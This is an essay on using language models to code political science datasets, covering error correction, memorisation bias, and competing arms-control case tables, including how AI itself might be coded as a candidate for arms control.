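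*Decoding the Legalese* (2026), a study of companies' privacy policies, used a blind test to compare a model's codes with human codes. One person coded statements without seeing the model's codes. When the two differed, another person chose the more accurate answer without knowing which was the model's. The human codes did not come out ahead in any of the comparisons, and the model's codes were ahead by a statistically significant margin in four.

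### Definitions and familiar words

A model's training data contain many uses of a word like "protest", and the model's codes may reflect those uses more than the codebook's definition. This matters because codebooks define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records American protests, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while the CAMEO coding scheme excludes them.

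Halterman and Keith test for this by altering the codebook. They attach each label to the wrong definition and check whether the model's codes follow the label or the definition. They also add a rule that a category doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant, and then insert such a mention. Two small models did badly on these tests. In one comparison, a model scored higher with the labels alone than with labels and definitions.

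In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on four small models, using news reports and 15 categories. The categories draw fine distinctions. For example, a hunger strike is a threat when someone announces it, a protest when someone carries it out, and a form of yielding when someone ends it. Average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive codes that are right with the share of true cases it finds, rose from 0.457 with labels alone to 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. But reversing the order of the entries in the fuller codebook changed 21.2 percent of the codes on 312 reports. Coding treaties requires similar distinctions, such as between governments that promise a ban and those that enforce or lift one, so it is worth recoding a sample with the codebook shuffled before trusting the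 rest.

The evidence on newer models is more favourable. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models and three people code the same 100 texts for each. In the seven studies where people agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 between people, and 0.47–0.64 between people and every model except the oldest. In the other seven, it fell to 0.28 between people, and 0.29–0.44 between people and the models. The models also agreed with the three people more closely than 165 crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) did, which extends a 2023 finding by Gilardi and colleagues that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers.

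One of the 14 questions was about an adversary's domestic politics. Rewriting its codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases raised alpha between the human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54–0.64. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that vague rules cause much of what looks like model error, and that researchers shouldn't assume the human code is right. That seems fair, but the three human coders were Nakamura, Tan and Yean, who had no training or practice on the tasks, so matching them is easier than matching a trained team.

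Case histories look harder to code. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. On the main set of 115 features, the best model had an F1 of 0.41. Scores were lower on longer texts and much lower on features with several possible values than on yes-or-no features, so models may do poorly on a column like "failed, mixed, successful". On six features that two people had coded independently, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.57 between the people and 0.23 between the models. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small GPT-5 Nano, so stronger ones would probably score higher now.

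People in that study tended to miss features that were present, while most models reported features that were absent. The models' kind of error would do more damage in a table of technologies. Suppose states governed 10 of 100 technologies. A model that wrongly found governance in a tenth of the other 90 would add nine false cases and nearly double the apparent rate of governance.

### From coding errors to wrong conclusions

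Coding errors matter most when they correlate with a variable being studied. If a model is more likely to code a treaty as successful because it has a famous inspectorate, a regression will make inspectors appear effective even if they aren't.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often coding by language models leads to the wrong conclusion. They ran 37 coding tasks from published social science through 18 models, with several wordings of each prompt, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each result with the one from human codes. The conclusion was wrong about 31 percent of the time with the best models and 50 percent with the smallest. Someone free to pick the model and the wording could produce a false effect for 94.4 percent of the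 hypotheses where the human codes showed none, and could reverse the direction of 68.3 percent of the real effects.

The 31 percent error rate is less serious than it sounds, because a result counts as wrong even if a small shift moves it across the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Random codes would give wrong results about 53 percent of the time. The best model tested was GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. But even on one task where the coding was accurate, with an F1 of 0.96, 16 percent of the conclusions were wrong.

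Tables of governance cases are so small that a single wrong code can matter. A model that wrongly coded one more of Scharre and Lamberth's six informal arrangements as a success would raise the group's strict success rate from 33 to 50 percent.

### Correcting the estimate with a hand-coded sample

A researcher with too many texts to read can have a language model code them all, hand-code a random sample, measure the model's error on that sample, and use that error to correct the final estimate. Two related methods, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, do this. A researcher could use either one to estimate, for example, what share of 1,000 old safety laws gave inspectors a right of entry.

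1. The researcher picks 100 laws at random, and people code them without seeing the model's codes.
2. The model codes all 1,000. Among the 900 laws that nobody hand-coded, it finds a right of entry in 360, or 40 percent.
3. The researcher compares the two sets of codes on the 100 laws.

| | Person: yes | Person: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 31 | 11 |
| Model: no | 2 | 56 |

4. The model said yes 42 times and people said yes 33 times, so the model overcounts by 9 points. The corrected estimate is 40 − 9 = 31 percent.

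The model's estimate of 40 percent has a narrow 95 percent confidence interval, about 37 to 43, that excludes the corrected figure. Hand-coding alone gives 33 percent, with an interval of 24 to 42. The corrected interval is 23 to 39, so the model's codes add a little precision.

The general formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) puts a weight λ on the model's codes:

estimate = λ × (average model code on the 900) + average of (human code − λ × model code) on the 100

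The example uses λ = 1. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and a well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from hand-coding alone. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the amount of hand-coding needed falls by roughly the share of variation in the human codes that the model's codes explain. In the example that share is about 55 percent, which would save around half the hand-coding. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that the gains in practice are often small or negligible.

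A regression needs a value for every row, so design-based supervised learning adjusts individual rows. For each hand-coded law, it subtracts the model's code from the person's code, divides the difference by the law's chance of being in the sample (0.1 here), and adds the result to the model's code. A law that the model coded 1 and a person coded 0 becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. This value is meaningless for a single law, but the errors in the sample represent the errors in all 1,000 laws, and the adjusted values average 31.2 percent.

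*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced this method and reported low bias across 18 tasks. However, Baumann and colleagues found that corrections like this one brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A correction also cannot show which of the other 900 codes are wrong, so it does not help someone looking up a particular law. For a table with only 44 rows, like Scharre and Lamberth's, hand-coding everything is simpler.

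These corrections also assume that the human codes are right. Nakamura and colleagues suggest marking the texts where more than one code is defensible, then calculating the result once with all of them coded 0 and once with all of them coded 1. The success rate of 32 to 85 percent in Scharre and Lamberth's table is such a range. Disagreement between models helps identify these ambiguous texts, because models in the study disagreed much more often on texts that people disagreed about.

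### Cases whose endings are in the training data

A human coder may know that the laser ban held, but a language model's training data probably include the treaty and commentary on it, and perhaps a table that lists codes for the ban.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori 2026) shows how a book's conclusion can leak into a score meant to test it. Songhori had four models rate the power of the state and of civil society in 12 countries, mostly decade by decade and without source texts, to quantify the argument of a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The instructions warn against scoring a period by its later outcomes. For Britain in 1829–38, the model listed the main events, then added that the book treats this era as one of balanced growth between state and society. Songhori's method inserts that list into the scoring prompt, so the prompt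 included the book's conclusion.

One way to test whether a model is coding from its training data is to ask for the code without supplying any documents. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does this with company forecasts, reasoning that any definite answer must come from the training data. A researcher could ask a model for the military value of blinding lasers in January 1995, first with no documents and then with documents that stop at that date. If the codes match, the documents may not have affected the answer.

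Another option is to hide the technology's name from the model. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites evidence that masking company names in news headlines can work, along with research that points the other way. Researchers can check whether masking worked by asking the model to name the hidden technology. Masking would probably fail for blinding lasers, because any description of what the weapon does to eyes would identify it, and deleting that description would remove the evidence of how horrible the weapon is. In such cases, people rather than a model should code the causes.

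Models may also have memorised the dataset used as a benchmark. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, tried to rule this out with V-Dem, a dataset in which experts rate countries' political systems, by using ratings for 2023, which came out after the models' training data ended. But ratings for earlier years were already public, and many change little from one year to the next. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that every model did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. This is consistent with models recalling earlier ratings, although changes may simply be harder to code.

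*Coding with the machines* similarly extends an existing dataset beyond its public version. Researchers can't extend closed historical cases this way, but they can alter the documents instead. Jo and Gartzke, for example, date India's nuclear weapons to 1988. If a researcher changes that year to 1986 throughout the sources and the model still answers 1988, the answer came from its training data.

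Repeated runs of one model can't replace several coders. Goodall and colleagues ran some models ten times and took the most common answer, which typically added only 0.01 to 0.02 to F1. Using different models is better, but they learn from overlapping texts and may make the same mistakes. Weidmann and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated countries 0.28 points lower than the experts on average, while Llama 3.1 rated them 0.5 points higher. Averaging the two cut the gap to about 0.1, but only because their errors happened to be in opposite directions. Counting shared mistakes on the hand-coded rows shows how much a second model adds. If two models each get 20 percent of rows wrong independently, they should both be wrong on about 4 percent. If they are both wrong on 15 percent, the second model adds little.

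A model can also cite a passage that doesn't support its code. A simple program can check that the quotation is in the source. A person who sees only the passage and the codebook can then choose a value, and if it differs from the model's, the passage isn't enough to support the code. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), a linguistics study, five people made their own predictions for 180 cases from the model's evidence, and separately judged whether its stated reasons contradicted that evidence. An accurate quotation can still mislead if, for example, the model quotes the cluster munitions treaty's main ban but misses the exemptions in the definitions. Asking the model for the strongest passage against its code would help catch this.

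### Recoding under other definitions

Songhori's exercise made about 1,600 calls to the models, cost roughly $15 and took a few hours. At that price, researchers can recode a dataset whenever someone disputes a definition. They could date the start of each nuclear programme in three ways, from the leader's decision, the first work with no civilian use, and the first activity that outsiders noticed, then refit the hazard model to each set of dates. That would answer Montgomery and Sagan's complaint about untested start dates. They could also code every arms control agreement twice, once for whether states kept to its text and once for whether it achieved its purpose.

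People still have to hand-code a sample under each definition, because the model's error rates change with the wording. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) tries three versions of a codebook on the Pakistan violence data. Between the first version and the last, the share of terrorism cases the model found fell from 50 to 42 percent, while the share of riots it found rose from 76 to 82 percent.

Because language models make recoding quick, researchers can also more easily try ten definitions and publish only the one that gives the result they want. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. Researchers could do the same with definitions by fixing the list before running the model and publishing a dataset column for each one.

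## The same cases in different tables, and AI as a new row

Comparing a dataset with another that covers the same history can show how much it depends on its definitions. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) covered much of the same history as Scharre and Lamberth, but to learn how a technology's civilian uses affect states' chances of limiting its military ones. The two teams mostly agree about what happened, but their final codes for some famous cases look like opposites.

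Vaynman and Volpe treat each technology as one episode for as long as its character stayed roughly the same. They list 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, in the modern era, and split several by date, which makes 29 episodes. Drones, for example, have a second episode starting in 2006, when the United States issued its first commercial licence for them and civilian drones began to resemble military ones.

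Vaynman and Volpe code two main features of each episode. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of the technology. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If a technology is hard to distinguish, states need close monitoring to catch cheating. If it is highly integrated, inspectors will see a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement, so states want to keep them out. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" and expect almost no agreements there. Their outcome variable is whether states reached a formal agreement and how they planned to check compliance, whereas Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states held back.

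### Four cases, two verdicts

| Case | Scharre and Lamberth | Vaynman and Volpe | Where the conflict lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | "generally successful, with some exceptions" | a flawed exception in the dead zone | definition of success |
| Anti-satellite weapons | "successful, but currently threatened in multipolar world" | a run of failed negotiations | unit, and partly the facts |
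| Limits on navies between the world wars | "short lived" | agreements reached | definition of success, date of judgement |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | "successful (lasted ~250 years)" | not in the dataset | unit |

Both teams mention the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union kept running after it signed the ban. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban as a success anyway, and in their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they add that a partly successful agreement can still reduce the harm of war. Vaynman and Volpe care more about whether the parties could catch one another cheating. The negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would have found inspections too intrusive, and an effort to add it failed in 2002. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better.

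Scharre and Lamberth's definition of success counts restraint in development as well as in use, so "generally successful" looks like a generous rating for a treaty that one of its two main negotiators broke from the start. The rating is easier to defend as an average over all the members. But the United States had already decided to end its programme before the treaty, so some of the restraint in that average would have happened anyway. One row per state, with a column for whether the state had a programme to give up, would let both teams work from the same table.

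**Anti-satellite weapons.** The Soviet Union and the United States both showed they could attack satellites, and both cancelled their programmes in the 1980s. Scharre and Lamberth code this as tacit cooperation. Vaynman and Volpe look for formal agreements. They find that talks failed in 1978–79 and 1987–89, and that the United States rejected Soviet proposals in between. Their codebook has no value for unspoken restraint, and Scharre and Lamberth's table has no row for the failed talks.

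The failed talks illustrate low distinguishability. Soviet negotiators wanted to list the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, since a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that letting Soviet inspectors examine American space systems could expose secrets and harm civilian uses of space.

The two teams may also disagree about the facts. Scharre and Lamberth say the two countries refrained from an arms race, while Vaynman and Volpe describe Soviet tests from the mid-1970s, a successful American test in 1985 and no limits on military competition. A yearly count of tests and deployed weapons would help settle this, as would evidence on why each side cancelled its programme. Scharre and Lamberth think states hold back mostly for fear that a rival will respond in kind. If Washington and Moscow instead each lost interest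 for its own reasons, such as cost, the case doesn't belong in a table of arms control.

**Navies.** Nobody disputes that the naval limits of 1922 and 1930 lapsed in 1936 after Japan refused to renew them. The two teams also agree on why the treaties needed no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe code agreements that states checked with their own intelligence, and count them as strong support for their theory.

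A coder working in 1930 would probably have called the naval limits a success. They lasted 14 years and New START, which Scharre and Lamberth include in a row coded "successful", lasted 15, both until their planned expiry. Scharre and Lamberth probably coded the naval limits "short lived" more because of the world war that followed than because of how long they lasted. Vaynman and Volpe's code has the opposite weakness, because no later event can change it. They do note that the 1922 treaty set off a race to build heavy cruisers up to its limits, so it moved some of the competition elsewhere even while it held.

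Vaynman and Volpe's dataset leaves out Tokugawa Japan's gun controls for two reasons. Their firearms case covers rifles, which have a grooved barrel that spins the bullet, and excludes smooth-bored muskets like the ones Japanese soldiers carried. They also study agreements between states, and the shogunate, Japan's military government, acted alone. Scharre and Lamberth do include rulers' orders to their own subjects. Maas's survey lists the same history under technologies that government policy delayed, a category based on the cause of the delay and not on whether the policy succeeded.

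The shogunate never banned guns. According to Scharre and Lamberth, it ordered gunsmiths to move to one city in 1607 and from 1609 paid them salaries whether or not they made anything. It then bought only 250 to 300 small guns every other year. A century of such orders comes to 12,500–15,000 guns, enough for about 3 percent of Japan's half a million samurai. Scharre and Lamberth add that Japan had little use for guns because it faced no serious foreign threat and fought almost no battles at home. That makes the case closer to the bans on weapons on the moon or the seabed than to a state giving up something valuable. They list the motive as political control, so the case isn't an example of fear of harm stopping a technology either. The policy controlled guns, but it had left Japan poorly defended by 1853, when an American fleet arrived to force the country to open to trade and the cannons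 defending the coast were over 200 years old.

### How much one code can matter

Vaynman and Volpe support their theory by tracing negotiations for evidence that officials worried about missing violations or giving away secrets, not with a statistical test. But their counts are small enough to show how much a single coding decision can change them.

In the dead zone, states reached an agreement in 1 of 5 episodes, biotechnology since 1953. Among technologies that were just as hard to distinguish but had a niche role, they reached an agreement in 3 of 6 episodes: early biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large in the expected direction if the 4 agreements had been spread at random across the 11 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe didn't run this test, but the calculations below apply it to their counts.

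| Change to the codes | Agreements in the dead zone | Agreements among hard-to-distinguish niche technologies | One-sided probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.35 |
| Biological Weapons Convention counts as a failure | 0 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.12 |
| Unspoken restraint on anti-satellite weapons counts as an agreement | 2 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.61 |
| Biotechnology since 1953 joins chemical weapons | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 0.11 |
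| Chemical weapons join biotechnology since 1953 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.65 |
| Convention counts as a failure, and two cases drop out | 0 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.048 |

Recoding the convention alone takes the probability from 0.35 to 0.12. The third line uses Scharre and Lamberth's verdict on anti-satellite weapons, which makes the pattern almost disappear. The last line also drops early rifles and hypersonic vehicles, which Vaynman and Volpe themselves call neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive. Those two choices, both easy to defend, bring the result below the usual 0.05 threshold.

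The fourth and fifth lines concern a problem in the codebook. Chemical weapons and post-1953 biotechnology have identical codes: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. The codes don't determine whether each case belongs in the dead zone or among the niche technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe looked at whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in the negotiations. The chemical industry was used to government inspectors and had few valuable secrets left by the 1990s, so governments persuaded it to accept inspections. Biotechnology companies had discoveries to protect and opposed them. This account of both cases is convincing, but it uses the negotiations to choose the zone and then uses the zone to explain the negotiations. That circularity is hard to avoid once the coder knows how the negotiations ended.

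The choice of cases matters as much as the codes. Vaynman and Volpe leave out technologies that only serve as components of weapons, improve weapons or help to make them, such as semiconductors and electricity. They give quick codes to 12 of these and rate ten as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No state has seriously tried to limit them. Adding the ten to the dead zone as failures would make it 1 success in 15 cases and lower the probability to 0.05. Vaynman and Volpe were right to leave them out because, as they point out, states had little reason to want limits on such technologies in the first place, so counting them would have made the theory look better supported than it is.

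The better evidence for the theory comes from particular negotiations. In 1964 the United States wanted inspections of Soviet missile sites and space-launch sites, because the two programmes shared rockets and launch pads. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the SALT talks of the 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, and American negotiators no longer asked for inspections. Coe and Vaynman had earlier attributed this change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, so they attribute it to the rockets instead. Satellites and rockets changed within a few years of each other, so a table with one row for each negotiation couldn't separate their effects, but documents that record what officials worried about can.

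### Does coding create false precision?

A historian might take those probabilities as an argument against coding altogether. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability from a technology's physical properties, how people develop it, how armies deploy it and how quickly civilian versions become weapons, and then reduce all of this to "high" or "low". They code space technology before 1970 as "high", even though there was an internal American debate, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised objections, and views were mixed on whether the United States could detect every suspicious object in orbit. Officials were confident mainly about spotting large deployments of nuclear weapons. A reader who sees only "high" would think the matter had been simple, and someone who uses that code in a test and reports 0.048 is claiming more precision than anyone had at any stage.

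People who compare cases in prose make the same judgements as coders, but don't show them. Someone who likens AI to nuclear weapons in an essay also decides which features count, which treaties worked and which cases to leave out, but readers can't change one of those decisions and see what follows. Anyone can recode the Biological Weapons Convention, because Vaynman and Volpe printed its code along with their reasons and doubts. They also tell coders to go back at the end and check whether drawing a technology's boundaries differently would change its codes.

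This reply seems right about the codes but not about the arithmetic that people do with them. Readers can see the judgement behind a code when it comes with a written reason, but they can't see the dozens of judgements behind a single probability. For 11 episodes, reporting the range from 0.048 to 0.65 is more honest than reporting any one value in it. Coders can also reduce the harm by adding a "borderline" value. Early satellites would then probably stay "high", with a note, and the chemical and biological cases would no longer look like clear members of different groups.

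### Entering AI in the table

AI has no row in either dataset. Scharre and Lamberth list only attempts to control particular weapons. Vaynman and Volpe exclude enabling technologies, and Scharre and Lamberth describe AI as one, comparing it to electricity. Vaynman and Volpe also exclude means of production, which would include training AI models, although they treat the production of enriched uranium and plutonium as part of their nuclear case. They still apply their theory to AI and predict that it will fall in the dead zone. Counting AI as another failure because of that prediction would treat the prediction as evidence for the theory that produced it.

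A coder can still fill in the columns, but first has to choose the unit, such as AI in general or the training of frontier models (the very large computing runs that produce the most capable systems). The table gives possible codes for December 2026.

| Column | AI in general | Training of frontier models | Does the code change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | low | low | no |
| Civilian integration | high | high | no |
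| Military integration | high | low for now, but disputable | yes |
| Clarity of a possible rule | low | fairly high | yes |
| Verifiability | low | partial and untested | yes |
| Number of developers | too many to count | 3 to at least 10 companies, in 1 to 3 countries | yes |
| Time to regulation in the EU | about 69 years | about 5 years, or "no rule yet" | yes |

**Distinguishability** is low for both units. Scharre and Lamberth note that a "smart" missile can look the same as a "dumb" one because the difference is in the software. A single training run can also produce a model that helps companies write code and helps armies choose targets. But the low rating matters less for training, because a limit on every run above a certain size wouldn't require anyone to tell military runs from civilian ones. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missiles, since a limit on only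 those with nuclear warheads would have been harder to check. The drawback is that civilian developers give up as much as the armed forces do.

**Integration** depends more on whether the unit is AI in general or the training of frontier models. AI in general is spreading through both the civilian economy and the armed forces, so its integration is high in both. Frontier training is expensive and happens in few places, which makes it resemble nuclear technology. Inspectors at a commercial data centre would learn little about an army's tanks or bases, but they might learn a great deal about how a company builds its models, so civilian integration stays high.

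These codes (low distinguishability, low military integration, high civilian integration) are the same as those for chemical weapons and biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the outcome in such cases depends on how much industry has to hide and how hard it resists. AI companies compete on unpublished methods and had little experience of government inspectors until recently, so they look more like the biotechnology industry than the chemical one, which suggests that AI belongs in the dead zone. Military integration could also rise if armies build more systems on frontier models, and inspecting a training run would then reveal something about weapons too. Space technology went from high distinguishability and low integration, the combination most favourable to agreements, to the dead zone in little more than a decade. Lamberth and Scharre make the related point that states may find it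 easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces rely on it.

**Clarity and verifiability** improve most when the unit is narrower. Scharre and Lamberth think that "no AI" would be as unworkable as a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialisation", because nobody could say what it covered. A limit on training can be a number. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But Scharre and Lamberth find that early bans on new technologies work better when they target the purpose of a weapon than when they fix technical details that may change. The 400-gram limit was the part of the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that went out of date. A training threshold will likewise miss equally capable models if developers learn to train them with less computing.

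Inspectors could check the software in a weapon, but Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could update it as soon as the inspectors left. Training AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could restrict large-scale computing if they found a way to observe or track it. No agreement has tested this, so "partial" is a guess about what verification could achieve, and it could be too high or too low.

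The two teams' choice of unit also explains much of their disagreement about AI. Vaynman and Volpe think the tension between detecting violations and disclosing secrets will defeat attempts to limit military AI. Scharre and Lamberth think states might control some specific uses, as they controlled poison gas without controlling chemistry. The teams don't disagree much about how hard software is to inspect, and both suggest that states could limit behaviour instead of capabilities. But states would then see violations only after the damage, and some uses, such as AI in nuclear command systems, might never be visible to a rival.

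**The number of developers** changes most of all. Millions of people build something with AI, and Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a broad agreement would need many parties. For frontier training, a coder who counts the makers of the strongest public models in late 2026 gets three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Including others that train their own large models, such as Meta, Amazon and SpaceX's AI division in the United States, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France, brings the count to at least ten. The number of countries is one, two or three, depending on how far behind the leaders a developer can be and still count. A negotiator might instead count the countries that control the supply of chips. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan, which it could do because the chipmakers used American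 equipment.

**Time to regulation** depends on the unit of analysis and the dates used to measure it. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules started to apply in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, duties on makers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce those duties from August 2026.

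| Clock starts at | Years to first bans | Years to duties on general-purpose models | Years to enforcement of those duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, 1956 | 69 | 69 | 70 |
| GPT-3, an early very large language model, May 2020 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

For AI in general, 69 years from the founding of the field is correct but not very informative, since there was little to regulate for most of that time. Five years from GPT-3 is a more useful figure for frontier models, although its end date is debatable because the EU AI Act gives models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. A coder who accepted the first binding rule in any country would use a much earlier end date, since China's rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

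The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it exempts systems used only for military purposes. If the question is when governments first limited military AI or training itself, the EU's cell should read "no rule yet, checked December 2026".
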